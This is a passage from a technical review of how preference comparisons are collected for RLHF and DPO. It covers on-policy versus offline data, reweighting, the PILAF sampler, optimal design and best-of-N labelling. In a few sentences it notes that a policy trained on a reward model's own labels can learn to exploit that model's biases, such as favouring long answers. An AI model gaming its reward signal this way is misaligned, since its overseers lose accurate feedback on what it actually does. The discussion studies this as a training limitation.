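Collecting fresh data thus replaces $1/\varepsilon^2$ with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ only in the term that contains the coverage constant. With $C(R)=400$ and $R=3$, reaching $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes 40,000 comparisons offline and about 1,400 on-policy. Reaching $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes 4 million offline and 90,000 on-policy. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio of offline to on-policy comparisons approaches $C(R)/R^2$, which is about 44 here.

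The offline bound applies to every method that uses only comparisons from the starting policy, so no choice of weights can beat it. However, it is a worst-case bound, which Kim and colleagues prove using a starting policy chosen to be unfavourable. Poor initial coverage also affects on-policy collection, because its first batch comes from $\pi_0$ too and must contain roughly $C(R)$ comparisons. Under a somewhat stronger assumption about how coverage changes with distance, the best schedule starts with a large batch, continues with progressively smaller ones, and ends with a large batch for precision.

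One experiment compared fresh and reused pairs by using DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy to summarize Reddit posts, with labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The on-policy version received new pairs in each of five rounds, while the off-policy version made five passes over the first round's pairs. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version kept improving, while the off-policy version levelled off early and then got slightly worse. But the on-policy version also received five times as many labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from fresh responses. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0 percent to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 percent over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3 percent after three off-policy passes.

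### Updating a separate reward model online

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested fresh collection with a separate reward model and up to 200,000 labels. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators. It converted its two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew the label at random. The team compared four methods:

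| Method | Source of the pairs | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Reward model first, then policy |
| Periodic | Latest policy, renewed every 25,600 labels | Both retrained from the start on all labels so far |
| Online | Current policy, renewed every 64 labels | Both adjusted after every batch |
| Information-directed | As online, but choosing the pair whose label is most uncertain | As online, with 100 extra reward outputs to measure uncertainty |

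All three alternatives did much better than the offline method. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline method reached with 200,000. That tenfold reduction comes from both fresh responses and a deliberate choice of pairs, so it overstates the effect of fresh responses alone.

The online methods also trained the policy differently. They drew 16 responses per prompt and updated the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, while the offline method used random pairs. They also added a small positive constant to the training signal for both responses in a pair, because without it the online policy's performance collapsed after some number of batches. The periodic method best isolates the effect of freshness, because it used the same update rules as the offline method and differed mainly in which policy generated the later pairs.

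Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels with their best method would match a billion offline labels. This projection extends a fitted curve to 5,000 times their largest dataset, so it is much less certain than the tenfold figure. The simulated annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the gains cannot come from handling disagreements that no scores could represent.

### Whose responses should the reward model learn from?

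A more direct comparison holds the amount of data roughly constant and changes only the model that wrote it. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge solutions to mathematical problems, then used its judgements as the reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score. It was trained on "correct" or "incorrect" labels from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, rather than on preferences between two responses. For the on-policy version of the training data, the small policy wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the team selected 18,774 labelled examples, half correct and half incorrect. For the other versions, a weaker or a stronger model wrote the solutions.

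| Judge's training data | Policy's average on five competitions | Average without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Solutions by Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Solutions by Qwen3 8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| Solutions by the policy itself | 43.4 | 45.9 |

Before this training, the policy averaged 35.2. Every trained judge became more accurate on new solutions from the source it was trained on, but only the judge trained on the policy's own solutions produced a better policy than the untrained judge did. The size of this advantage depends heavily on one competition, HMMT 2024. Without it, the lead over the untrained judge falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, and the lead over the two off-policy judges falls to 1.3.

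The policy generated its solutions once, before its training began, and nobody updated the judge afterwards. The experiment therefore supports matching the data to the policy at the start, but it does not measure what further rounds would add.

### Fresh responses without fresh labels

New responses are easy to get compared with human labels, so it would help if the responses alone were enough. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let a reward model label new responses by itself. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score for a prompt under the current policy. Responses that score clearly above this average are labeled good, and those clearly below it are labeled bad. Training pushes the scores of the two groups further apart, and the policy then trains on the updated rewards.

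SAVE, using a 4-billion-parameter policy, raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. More training on an existing preference dataset instead raised it to 76.4. SAVE reached 76.5 when the policy stayed fixed, so updating the policy added 0.8 points. With a weaker policy, the full method reached 76.7, and updating the policy added 0.3 points. A new policy trained with the improved reward model scored 54.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7 percent for one trained with the original.

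These gains may come from making the reward model apply what it has already learned more consistently, because its own scores contain no new evidence about what people prefer. Wang and colleagues argue that policy training leads to responses that the reward model scores wrongly, and that these responses are informative. But the reward model's own labels are least reliable on exactly those responses. If it wrongly favours long answers, it will label them as good, and training on those labels will strengthen the error. The benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so they don't measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the new policy's output.

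The labelling method also strongly affects accuracy. Replacing the learned average with the actual average of each group of responses reduced accuracy to about 69 percent. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest and using the ordinary logistic loss left accuracy at about 76 percent, no better than before.

### When off-policy or older pairs do as well

Responses from other models tend to be untypical of the policy being trained. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that, on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, every starting policy tested tended to give its own responses a higher probability than the dataset's. Responses from other models can still be useful, since a stronger model may write good answers that the policy doesn't yet produce.

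*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) offers evidence both for and against using a policy's own samples. Zhang and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt from EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, scored them with an existing reward model, and trained EuroLLM with DPO on selected pairs. Performance rose in 10 of 14 tests across seven languages. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the responses instead, the gains were usually smaller and often disappeared. On Danish, however, training on all languages together raised performance by 1.7 points with the smaller model's responses and 1.1 points with EuroLLM's own. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overall difference to which model wrote the data, not to the data's quality, but the only outside source they tried for EuroLLM was a smaller model, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

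Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs collected once with pairs renewed throughout training, on Danish tasks only. The fixed pairs improved the model by about 0.6 points, while the renewed pairs left it within 0.2 points of its starting level and gave more variable results. The fixed pairs came from 64 candidates per prompt and the renewed ones from 16, which may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that because the same reward model labels the new responses, the policy can learn to exploit its biases. They call this result suggestive. It is consistent with the view that fresh responses help only if the labeler can judge them reliably.

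### Feedback between policy and data over many rounds

In the coverage theory, the optimum stays fixed while the data improve. But if preferences contain a cycle or the reference policy moves, the optimum can change from round to round. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study both cases for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO increases a response's probability according to how often it beats responses from the sampling policy. They assume the preference probabilities $P$ are known exactly, which removes sampling error.

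Let $\lambda$ be the share of on-policy responses, $\pi_0$ a fixed source for the rest, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that determines how closely the reference follows the latest policy. The sampling policy in round $t$ and the average win rate of a response $y$ against it are

$$\mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0,\qquad W_t(y)=\sum_z\mu_t(z)\,P(y\succ z),$$

and the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\,b\,W_t(y)}.$$

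The update strength $b$ is the reciprocal of the KL penalty's coefficient. $W_t$ is the Borda score that also determines the order of a misspecified reward model's fitted scores.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12+a$, and that $\pi_0$ and the fixed reference are both uniform. Equal probabilities for the three responses are then a fixed point of the update. Close to that point, each round multiplies a small imbalance by the complex number

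$$\alpha\pm i\,\frac{a\,b\,\lambda}{\sqrt3}.$$

The real part preserves some of the existing imbalance, and the imaginary part shifts it towards the response that beats the current favourite. The imbalance grows when the squared size of this number exceeds 1:

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2b^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

With a cycle margin $a$ of 0.2, meaning preferences of 70 percent, and a reference-tracking weight $\alpha$ of 0.9, fully on-policy sampling becomes unstable once the strength $b$ exceeds about 3.8. If half the responses are on-policy, the threshold doubles to about 7.5. At a strength of 5, a small imbalance grows by about 7 percent per round under fully on-policy sampling, and the favourite cycles through all three responses about every 11 rounds. With half on-policy sampling, the imbalance shrinks by about 5 percent per round. A KL coefficient of 0.1 gives a strength of 10, which exceeds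 both thresholds.

A fixed reference ($\alpha=0$) raises the fully on-policy threshold to 8.7. If the reference is always the latest policy ($\alpha=1$), any amount of on-policy sampling makes the equal mixture unstable. Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point if

$$\alpha+\frac{b\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big\|_2<1,$$

where the norm is the matrix's largest singular value. This condition applies to any preferences, but it is cautious. In the worked case it requires $b\lambda$ to be below 0.58, far less than the value of 3.8 at which the instability begins.

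Consistent preferences lead to a different problem, in which the policy concentrates on one response. If the process settles at a policy $\pi$ while $\alpha<1$, rearranging the update gives

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{b}{1-\alpha}\,W(y)\right).$$

A tracking weight of 0.9 therefore has the same long-run effect as a fixed reference with one tenth of the KL penalty. With $\alpha=1$, the advantages add up without limit, and Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ends up giving all its probability to the top response. Their result covers strongly transitive preferences, meaning that if response A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A is preferred to C at least as strongly as A is to B or B is to C. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model always have this property.

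For $\alpha<1$ they prove a lower bound on the top response's probability and conclude that more on-policy sampling increases the concentration. But the bound depends on $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, so it is strongest at half on-policy sampling and gives no information at $\lambda=1$. It supports their conclusion about moving the reference better than their conclusion about sampling.

There is some evidence of the first effect in language models. Kim and colleagues ran REBEL, which replaces its reference with the latest policy every round. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8 percent in the third round and fell to 42.9 percent by the fifth, while a version that corrected for the accumulated changes rose to 44.1 percent. Ackermann and colleagues' staged method also moves its reference, and it improved over five stages. That result is compatible with the theory, which predicts trouble when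 the process continues for many rounds.

Chen and colleagues illustrated their results with HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 responses scored by people on several qualities. They took four responses per prompt, chose one quality at random for each pair, and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive sets. They applied the update formula 3,000 times to each set. Stronger updates and closer reference tracking increased oscillations in the sets with cycles and concentration in the strongly transitive sets.

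This test used no language model, and choosing the qualities at random helped create the cycles. The experiment confirms how the formula behaves on realistic score differences, but it doesn't show how often human preferences are cyclic or how often real training oscillates.

The proofs cover IPO, with a parallel analysis for DPO. They do not cover a separately trained reward model. On-policy sampling alone would not move the optimum of a well-specified reward model, but it could cause the same kind of feedback in a misspecified one. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, as the periodic method does, should reduce that feedback because the latest policy supplies only part of the data.

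### Differentiating through the policy's effect on its data

Ordinary RLHF treats the comparisons as fixed while it updates the reward model. But changing the reward model changes the policy, which changes the comparisons in the next round. PARL, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2023, accounts for this dependence with bilevel optimization, in which an outer problem chooses the reward and an inner problem finds the policy that this reward would produce.

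Suppose the outer problem is to minimise the logistic loss on the resulting policy's own pairs. Write $\ell_\theta(y,y')$ for the loss on a pair, averaged over the annotators' labels, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that is optimal under the scores $r_\theta$. The full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta]=\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta+\ell_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

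The first term is the usual reward-model gradient, and the second accounts for the change in the pairs. Computing the second term normally requires differentiating through the solution of the inner problem, which is impractical for a large model. SAIL (Ding et al., 2024) avoids this by using DPO's formula to express the scores in terms of the policy's own probabilities. This combines the two problems into one, so the second term needs only ordinary gradients of the policy.

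When the outer objective is this loss, the second term can reduce it by favoring pairs that are easier to predict. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the learned scores are exactly right, the first term is zero. But comparisons involving A have an average loss of 0.46, compared with 0.62 for B and 0.63 for C, because A usually loses and its comparisons are easy to predict. The second term therefore raises the score of A, the worst response. To avoid this, a bilevel method needs an outer objective that rewards good responses, or it has to limit the second term's influence. Either way, developers still need to collect labels for the new pairs.

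### Choosing between old and new labels

The choice depends largely on how many fresh labels the old data can replace. Under the normal model of log-ratios, 100,000 reweighted old comparisons are as precise as about 67,000 fresh ones at a divergence of 0.1 nats, and about 1,800 at 1 nat. Reweighting is clearly worth trying after a small update when the labels come from paid experts. Collecting new labels is usually better after a large update, or when another model supplies them cheaply.

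Developers can combine old and fresh comparisons. Suppose they have 540 distinct pairs from the old toy policy and collect 540 more from the new one. The old pairs alone have an effective sample size of 127. If the developers pool both sets and weight each pair by its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency in the pool, the effective sample size is 773. The old pairs thus add 233 to the 540 fresh ones, almost twice their effective sample size alone. The fresh data include many comparisons of B with C, so the largest weight falls from 6 to 1.7, and a few very heavy records no longer take up so much of the total weight relative to the old comparisons of A with C. If the reward model is close to well-specified, the developers can pool the two sets without weights.

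A small fresh sample is also the best check on a reweighted model, because it can include kinds of responses missing from the old data. With 500 new comparisons, a measured accuracy near 70 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a drop like the 15 points in Nie and colleagues' chatbot records, but too small to detect the differences of a point or less that separate many of the methods in these experiments.

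## Can the response pairs be chosen so that less correction is needed?

When developers collect new labels, they can draw the two responses in each pair from different distributions instead of drawing both independently from the current policy. They can also generate many responses and have annotators compare only some of the possible pairs.

### How the logistic slope misaligns the gradient

The argument of Feng and colleagues against ordinary on-policy sampling compares two gradients. In DPO, the learned score is $r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For a pair of responses, let $\Delta^*$ be the true score gap, $\Delta_\theta$ the learned gap and $g$ the gradient of $\Delta_\theta$. The true objective $J$ is the expected true score minus the KL penalty. Its gradient is

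$$\nabla J=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta)\,g\big],$$

while a step that reduces the preference loss follows

$$-\nabla L=\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_\theta))\,g\big].$$

The first expression contains the error in the score gap, and the second contains the error in the predicted probability. When the learned gap is close to the true one,

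$$\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta_\theta)\approx\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)\,(\Delta^*-\Delta_\theta),\qquad \sigma'(t)=\sigma(t)\,(1-\sigma(t)).$$

With on-policy pairs, the two gradients therefore differ by a factor inside the average, the slope $\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$. This slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. An error in the model's gap influences the loss less than half as much when that gap is 2 as when it is 0, although it affects $J$ equally in both cases.

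If the slope were the same for every pair, the two gradients would point in the same direction. The slopes are nearly equal when all the gaps are small. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, the toy policies have learned gaps of 0.18 and 0.36, where the slopes are 0.248 and 0.242. If the model is well-specified, both gradients are zero at the true scores. The mismatch then affects the steps training takes and how precise the result is, but with unlimited labels training still reaches the true scores.

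### PILAF's sampler

Feng and colleagues remove the slope by changing how often each pair occurs. The frequency they need is $\pi_\theta(y)\pi_\theta(y')/\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$, up to a constant, and the denominator has a convenient expansion:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)}=2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}.$$

The constant 2 corresponds to two ordinary draws from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to one draw from each of two altered policies,

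$$\pi^+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^+(x)},\qquad \pi^-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r_\theta(x,y)}}{Z^-(x)}.$$

The optimistic policy $\pi^+$ favours responses with high learned scores, and the conservative policy $\pi^-$ favours those with low ones. For each prompt, the theoretical version of the sampler (T-PILAF) makes a random choice. With probability

$$p_0(x)=\frac{Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}{1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)}$$

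it draws one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. Otherwise it draws both from $\pi_\theta$. The loss on each comparison also gets a weight proportional to $1+Z^+(x)Z^-(x)$, which keeps the balance between prompts correct. The gradient of the weighted loss then points directly against $\nabla J$, apart from a remainder that depends on the squared errors in the learned gaps. The constant in the bound on this remainder grows exponentially with the range of the scores, so the guarantee is useful only when the learned scores are already close to the true ones.

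In the toy case, suppose the old policy is the reference, the new one is the current policy, and $\beta=0.56$, which makes the learned scores 0, 1 and 2. T-PILAF raises the share of A–C comparisons among distinct pairs from 22 to 35 percent, because A and C have the largest predicted gap. Weighting ordinary on-policy pairs by $1/\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$ would give the same expected gradient, but it would put heavy weights on a few pairs with large gaps, whereas T-PILAF samples more of those pairs.

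The practical version, PILAF, makes two simplifications. It sets $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ to 1, so the random choice becomes a fair coin toss and the prompt weight disappears. It also applies the tilt one token at a time. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the current and reference models' logits for the next token, the optimistic and conservative samplers use

$$(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}.$$

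The conservative sampler moves partway back to the reference model, and the optimistic one moves further away from it. Feng and colleagues justify the first simplification by saying that $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are near 1 when $\beta$ is small. The coin toss depends only on their product, which equals the average of $e^{\Delta_\theta}$ over on-policy pairs. If the learned gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the product is 7.4 and the correct probability is 0.88, well above one half.

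A second theorem shows that, if the reward model is well-specified, the expected loss of value after $n$ T-PILAF comparisons is proportional to the number of parameters divided by $n$. The proof computes how much the score gradients vary among the current policy's responses, then replaces the current policy with the optimal one, so the result requires the two policies to be close.

### What PILAF saved in experiments

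Feng and colleagues tested PILAF with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and prompts from HH-RLHF. A reward model of the same size, Skywork-Reward, supplied the preference labels and scored the final policies on 8,550 test prompts. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and compared PILAF with three other ways of producing pairs. Vanilla sampling draws both responses from the current policy. Best-of-$n$ draws eight responses and sends the labeller the two with the highest and lowest scores under DPO's own implied reward. The hybrid method draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, and changes the DPO loss.

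Iterative training generated new response pairs for each pass through the prompts, and online training generated them at every step. PILAF is identical to vanilla sampling in the first iterative round, when the current policy is the reference, so all four methods started the second round from the same model. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

| Sampling | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
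|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(The paper prints −8.96 for the hybrid's online objective, but its reward and divergence imply −8.07.)

PILAF achieved the best objective value in both settings. In online training, its reward was almost the same as vanilla sampling's, so most of its advantage there came from a smaller divergence. It also did better than vanilla sampling when both started from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset.

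The reported saving of over 40 percent in annotation and computation comes from the iterative run, where PILAF reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues had already labelled the whole dataset by then, so the saving in labels assumes that a developer could collect fewer from the start. A PILAF pair also takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate as a vanilla pair, on average, because half the pairs need both the current and the reference model. Generating 40 percent fewer pairs would therefore reduce the computation for generation by only 10 percent.

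The results have no error bars. Like others that use a single gold model, the experiments leave out disagreement between annotators, and they don't test a separately trained reward model. Feng and colleagues describe an extension to PPO, but there the policy's log-ratios equal the learned scores only if training has reached the KL-penalised optimum.

### Designing the comparisons in advance

Optimal design starts from the same information matrices that determine the precision of the fitted scores, and chooses the pairs that make some measure of error as small as possible. Han and colleagues apply it to the first round of collection, before any labels exist. A developer generates a large pool of responses for each prompt and chooses a distribution $D$ over the pairs in it. With $g$ again the gradient of a pair's learned score gap, they minimise

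$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),\qquad \Sigma_D=\mathbb E_{D}\big[g\,g^\top\big],$$

where $I(\theta^*)$ is the Fisher information of the optimal policy and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. $\Sigma_D^\dagger$ is large in directions that the comparisons leave uncertain, and $I(\theta^*)$ measures how much each direction affects the policy. Han and colleagues prove that the value lost by DPO is at most a constant times this trace divided by $n$. They also prove a lower bound of the same form for every method of fitting a policy to those comparisons.

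When each response has its own score, the trace is proportional to the average variance of the estimated gaps, with pairs weighted by how often the optimal policy would produce them. The table treats the new toy policy as optimal and omits a factor of $1/\beta^2$.

| Choice of pairs | A and B | A and C | B and C | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy's distinct pairs | 67% | 22% | 11% | 0.88 |
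| Design computed from the old policy | 51% | 27% | 21% | 0.65 |
| All pairs equally often | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.54 |
| New policy's distinct pairs | 11% | 22% | 67% | 0.54 |
| Best possible design | 21% | 27% | 51% | 0.50 |

The best design depends on the optimal policy, which the developer doesn't know, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead. They prove that this works well if the two policies are close. In the toy case the two are far apart, and using the reference policy works better than sampling from the old policy but worse than choosing all pairs equally often.

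Their simulations were more favourable. With 16 candidate responses for each of 200 prompts, the substitute design lost 4 to 44 percent less value than Dope, an earlier optimal-design method, and 58 to 61 percent less than a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, choosing one pair from eight responses per prompt gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than taking an arbitrary pair. In a third test, they chose half or 60 percent of the 160,800 existing pairs in HH-RLHF and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on them. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this policy won more often than one trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. The baselines in both language tests were weak because neither used another selection method.

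The starting policy's coverage limits how fast ordinary on-policy training can improve. Kim and colleagues use optimal design to remove this dependence. Their sampler takes half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution $\pi^g$, computed before training. To build $\pi^g$, they first find a G-optimal design over the responses to each prompt, which minimises the largest variance of any prediction. They measure features relative to the prompt's average, because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. A second design decides how often to use each prompt.

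The algorithm needs two rounds. The fixed half of the first batch gives a rough estimate in every direction, so the policy fitted to it has good coverage of the optimal policy. Half of the second batch comes from this improved policy, which makes the estimate precise in the directions that matter for finding the optimal policy. With $d$ features and an optimum within distance $R$ of the start, each round needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this number doesn't depend on the coverage constant. In the toy case $\pi^g$ is uniform, and mixing it with the old policy raises the share of B–C comparisons in the first round from 11 to 22 percent.

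This guarantee assumes a well-specified linear model. The method also requires a separate optimisation over all possible responses to each prompt, which is impossible for free text unless a developer first restricts the responses to a pool. Kim and colleagues leave the amount of computation needed for the per-prompt designs as an open problem, and in their language-model experiments they test on-policy DPO and reward distillation instead of this sampler.

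### Active learning for a separate reward model

Active learning chooses each new comparison in the light of the labels so far. Zhao and Jun use it to train a separate reward model that ranks every pair in a fixed pool correctly. From the confidence intervals for the score gaps, their greedy method picks the pair with the largest

$$\text{half-width of the interval}-|\text{estimated gap}|.$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 and a half-width of 1.5, and another has a gap of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.6. A rule that only reduces uncertainty would choose the first pair. The greedy rule chooses the second, because the first pair's interval lies entirely above zero, so its order is already clear. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) takes the more general approach of reducing uncertainty, using D-optimal design to shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights in the reward model's last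 layer.

Zhao and Jun compare their rule with a width-only rule in a simple example with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one gap is $\varepsilon$ and the others are 1. They prove that the width-only rule needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. They also report better sample efficiency than existing methods on real preference data.

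This rule favours pairs with small estimated gaps, while PILAF produces more pairs with large ones. The rule is designed for ranking accuracy and PILAF for policy training. Ranking every pair correctly requires only that the sign of each gap be right, but the KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the gaps, so an error in a large gap still shifts probability between responses. A developer who wants a reward model for policy training therefore can't assume that the best design for ranking accuracy is also the best for the policy.

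### Mixing policies, or taking the best and worst

Simpler designs need no matrices. The table shows what several would produce in the toy case, with the new policy as the current one. The last column gives the effective sample size after reweighting to the new policy, as a share of the distinct pairs.

| Source of the two responses | A and B | A and C | B and C | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
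| Both from the old policy | 67% | 22% | 11% | 24% |
| One from each policy | 27% | 47% | 27% | 55% |
| Practical PILAF, $\beta=0.56$ | 10% | 33% | 58% | 95% |
| One from the new policy, one other at random | 20% | 35% | 45% | 84% |
| Best and worst of eight from the old policy | 42% | 58% | 0.06% | 0.1% |

Drawing one response from the current policy and one from the reference adds comparisons between what the policy writes now and what it used to write. It yields fewer comparisons between two typical new responses. Both policies' probabilities are available, and the exact pair weight for the current policy simplifies to the harmonic mean of the two response ratios:

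$$w=\frac{2}{1/\rho(y)+1/\rho(y')},\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The harmonic mean is much less extreme than the product. Its mean square is at most that of a single response ratio, while the product's mean square for two reference draws is the square of that value. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the divergence is 1 nat, 100,000 mixed pairs are worth at least 13,500 fresh ones, compared with 1,800 for pairs drawn entirely from the reference.

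Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that, when developers refit the preference model after every comparison, the total value this design loses over $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$, without any bonus for exploring uncertain responses. The proof relies on the KL penalty, which keeps the optimal policy's response ratios between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ when true scores are between 0 and 1. But the bound on the lost value is also multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Their simulations used $\beta=1$ and six possible responses, so they provide little evidence about the penalties common in practice.

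The second response can also come from a source other than the reference policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest of a fixed list of $m$ candidates, so the probability of comparing $a$ and $b$ is $(\pi(a)+\pi(b))/(m-1)$. This probability is known, and responses that are rare under the policy still appear in comparisons, but the method needs a finite list.

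PILAF's probabilities also stay known if the developer records the logits of both models. A pair can arise from either result of the coin toss, so its frequency is

$$\pi_\theta(y)\pi_\theta(y')+\tfrac12\big[\pi^+(y)\pi^-(y')+\pi^+(y')\pi^-(y)\big],$$

with the token-level samplers' actual probabilities for $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$. Feng and colleagues allow greedy or top-$p$ decoding, which would remove support and make an exact correction impossible. A developer should also not reweight PILAF pairs back to the current policy's pair frequencies without a reason, because doing so restores the slope mismatch that the sampler removed.

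Choosing the best and worst of $n$ responses adds comparisons between responses of very different quality and removes most comparisons in the middle. With eight draws from the old toy policy, B and C are the two extremes only if A never appears, so this pair becomes about 100 times rarer than under random pairing. The new policy would produce this pair more often than any other.

If a model's score selects the pair and an annotator then labels it, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment, the label is still genuine evidence. Many developers instead use the selection as the label. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show what the reward model learns in that case. If the winner is the best of $N$ draws and the loser is a separate, independent draw, the learned score, up to a constant, is

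$$\log\frac{F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N}{\mu(y)},$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a draw from $\mu$ is no better than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it is worse. This score ranks the responses correctly, but its gaps depend on the sampling policy and on $N$. For $N=4$, the gaps between A and B and between B and C are 2.1 and 0.7 with the old policy, and 4.4 and 3.0 with the new one. The sampling policy influences which response the record lists as the winner, so pair weights can't correct the difference. When the loser comes from the same $N$ draws, the better response always wins, so the scores have no natural size, as with noiseless gold-model labels.

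A larger $N$ widens the margins but lowers the connectivity of the comparisons. In synthetic tests, Pukdee and colleagues found that larger $N$ gave higher accuracy with few labels, but with 131,072 labels $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 labels with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with $N=2$, but required generating twice as many responses. Larger $N$ never did worse than smaller $N$ on these prompts, possibly because the test pairs did not cover the full range of responses. Choosing extremes is therefore a reasonable way to train the current reward model with fewer expensive labels, but it leaves little data for a later policy whose responses are all good.

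Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, object to pairing the responses with the highest and lowest implied DPO reward, because that reward may have little to do with what a particular user wants. They estimate how much a DPO step on a pair would raise an outside measure of quality $q$, and find that the gain is roughly proportional to $\rho(y_w)q(y_w)-\rho(y_l)q(y_l)$, so the choice of pair depends on the response ratios $\rho$. This quantity changes if a constant is added to every $q$, which is awkward for preference scores because their zero point is arbitrary.

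### Keeping a later correction possible

For pairs chosen from a pool, the simplest record to keep is the probability with which the rule chose each pair, given that pool. If the pool holds $m$ independent draws from $\mu$, and the rule chose $\{y,y'\}$ with probability $s$, an unbiased weight for a later policy $\pi$ is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)\,\mu(y'\mid x)}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom m2\,s}.$$

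The developer then doesn't need to know how the rule would have behaved on other pools. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so a pair chosen with probability 0.25 has its usual weight divided by 7.

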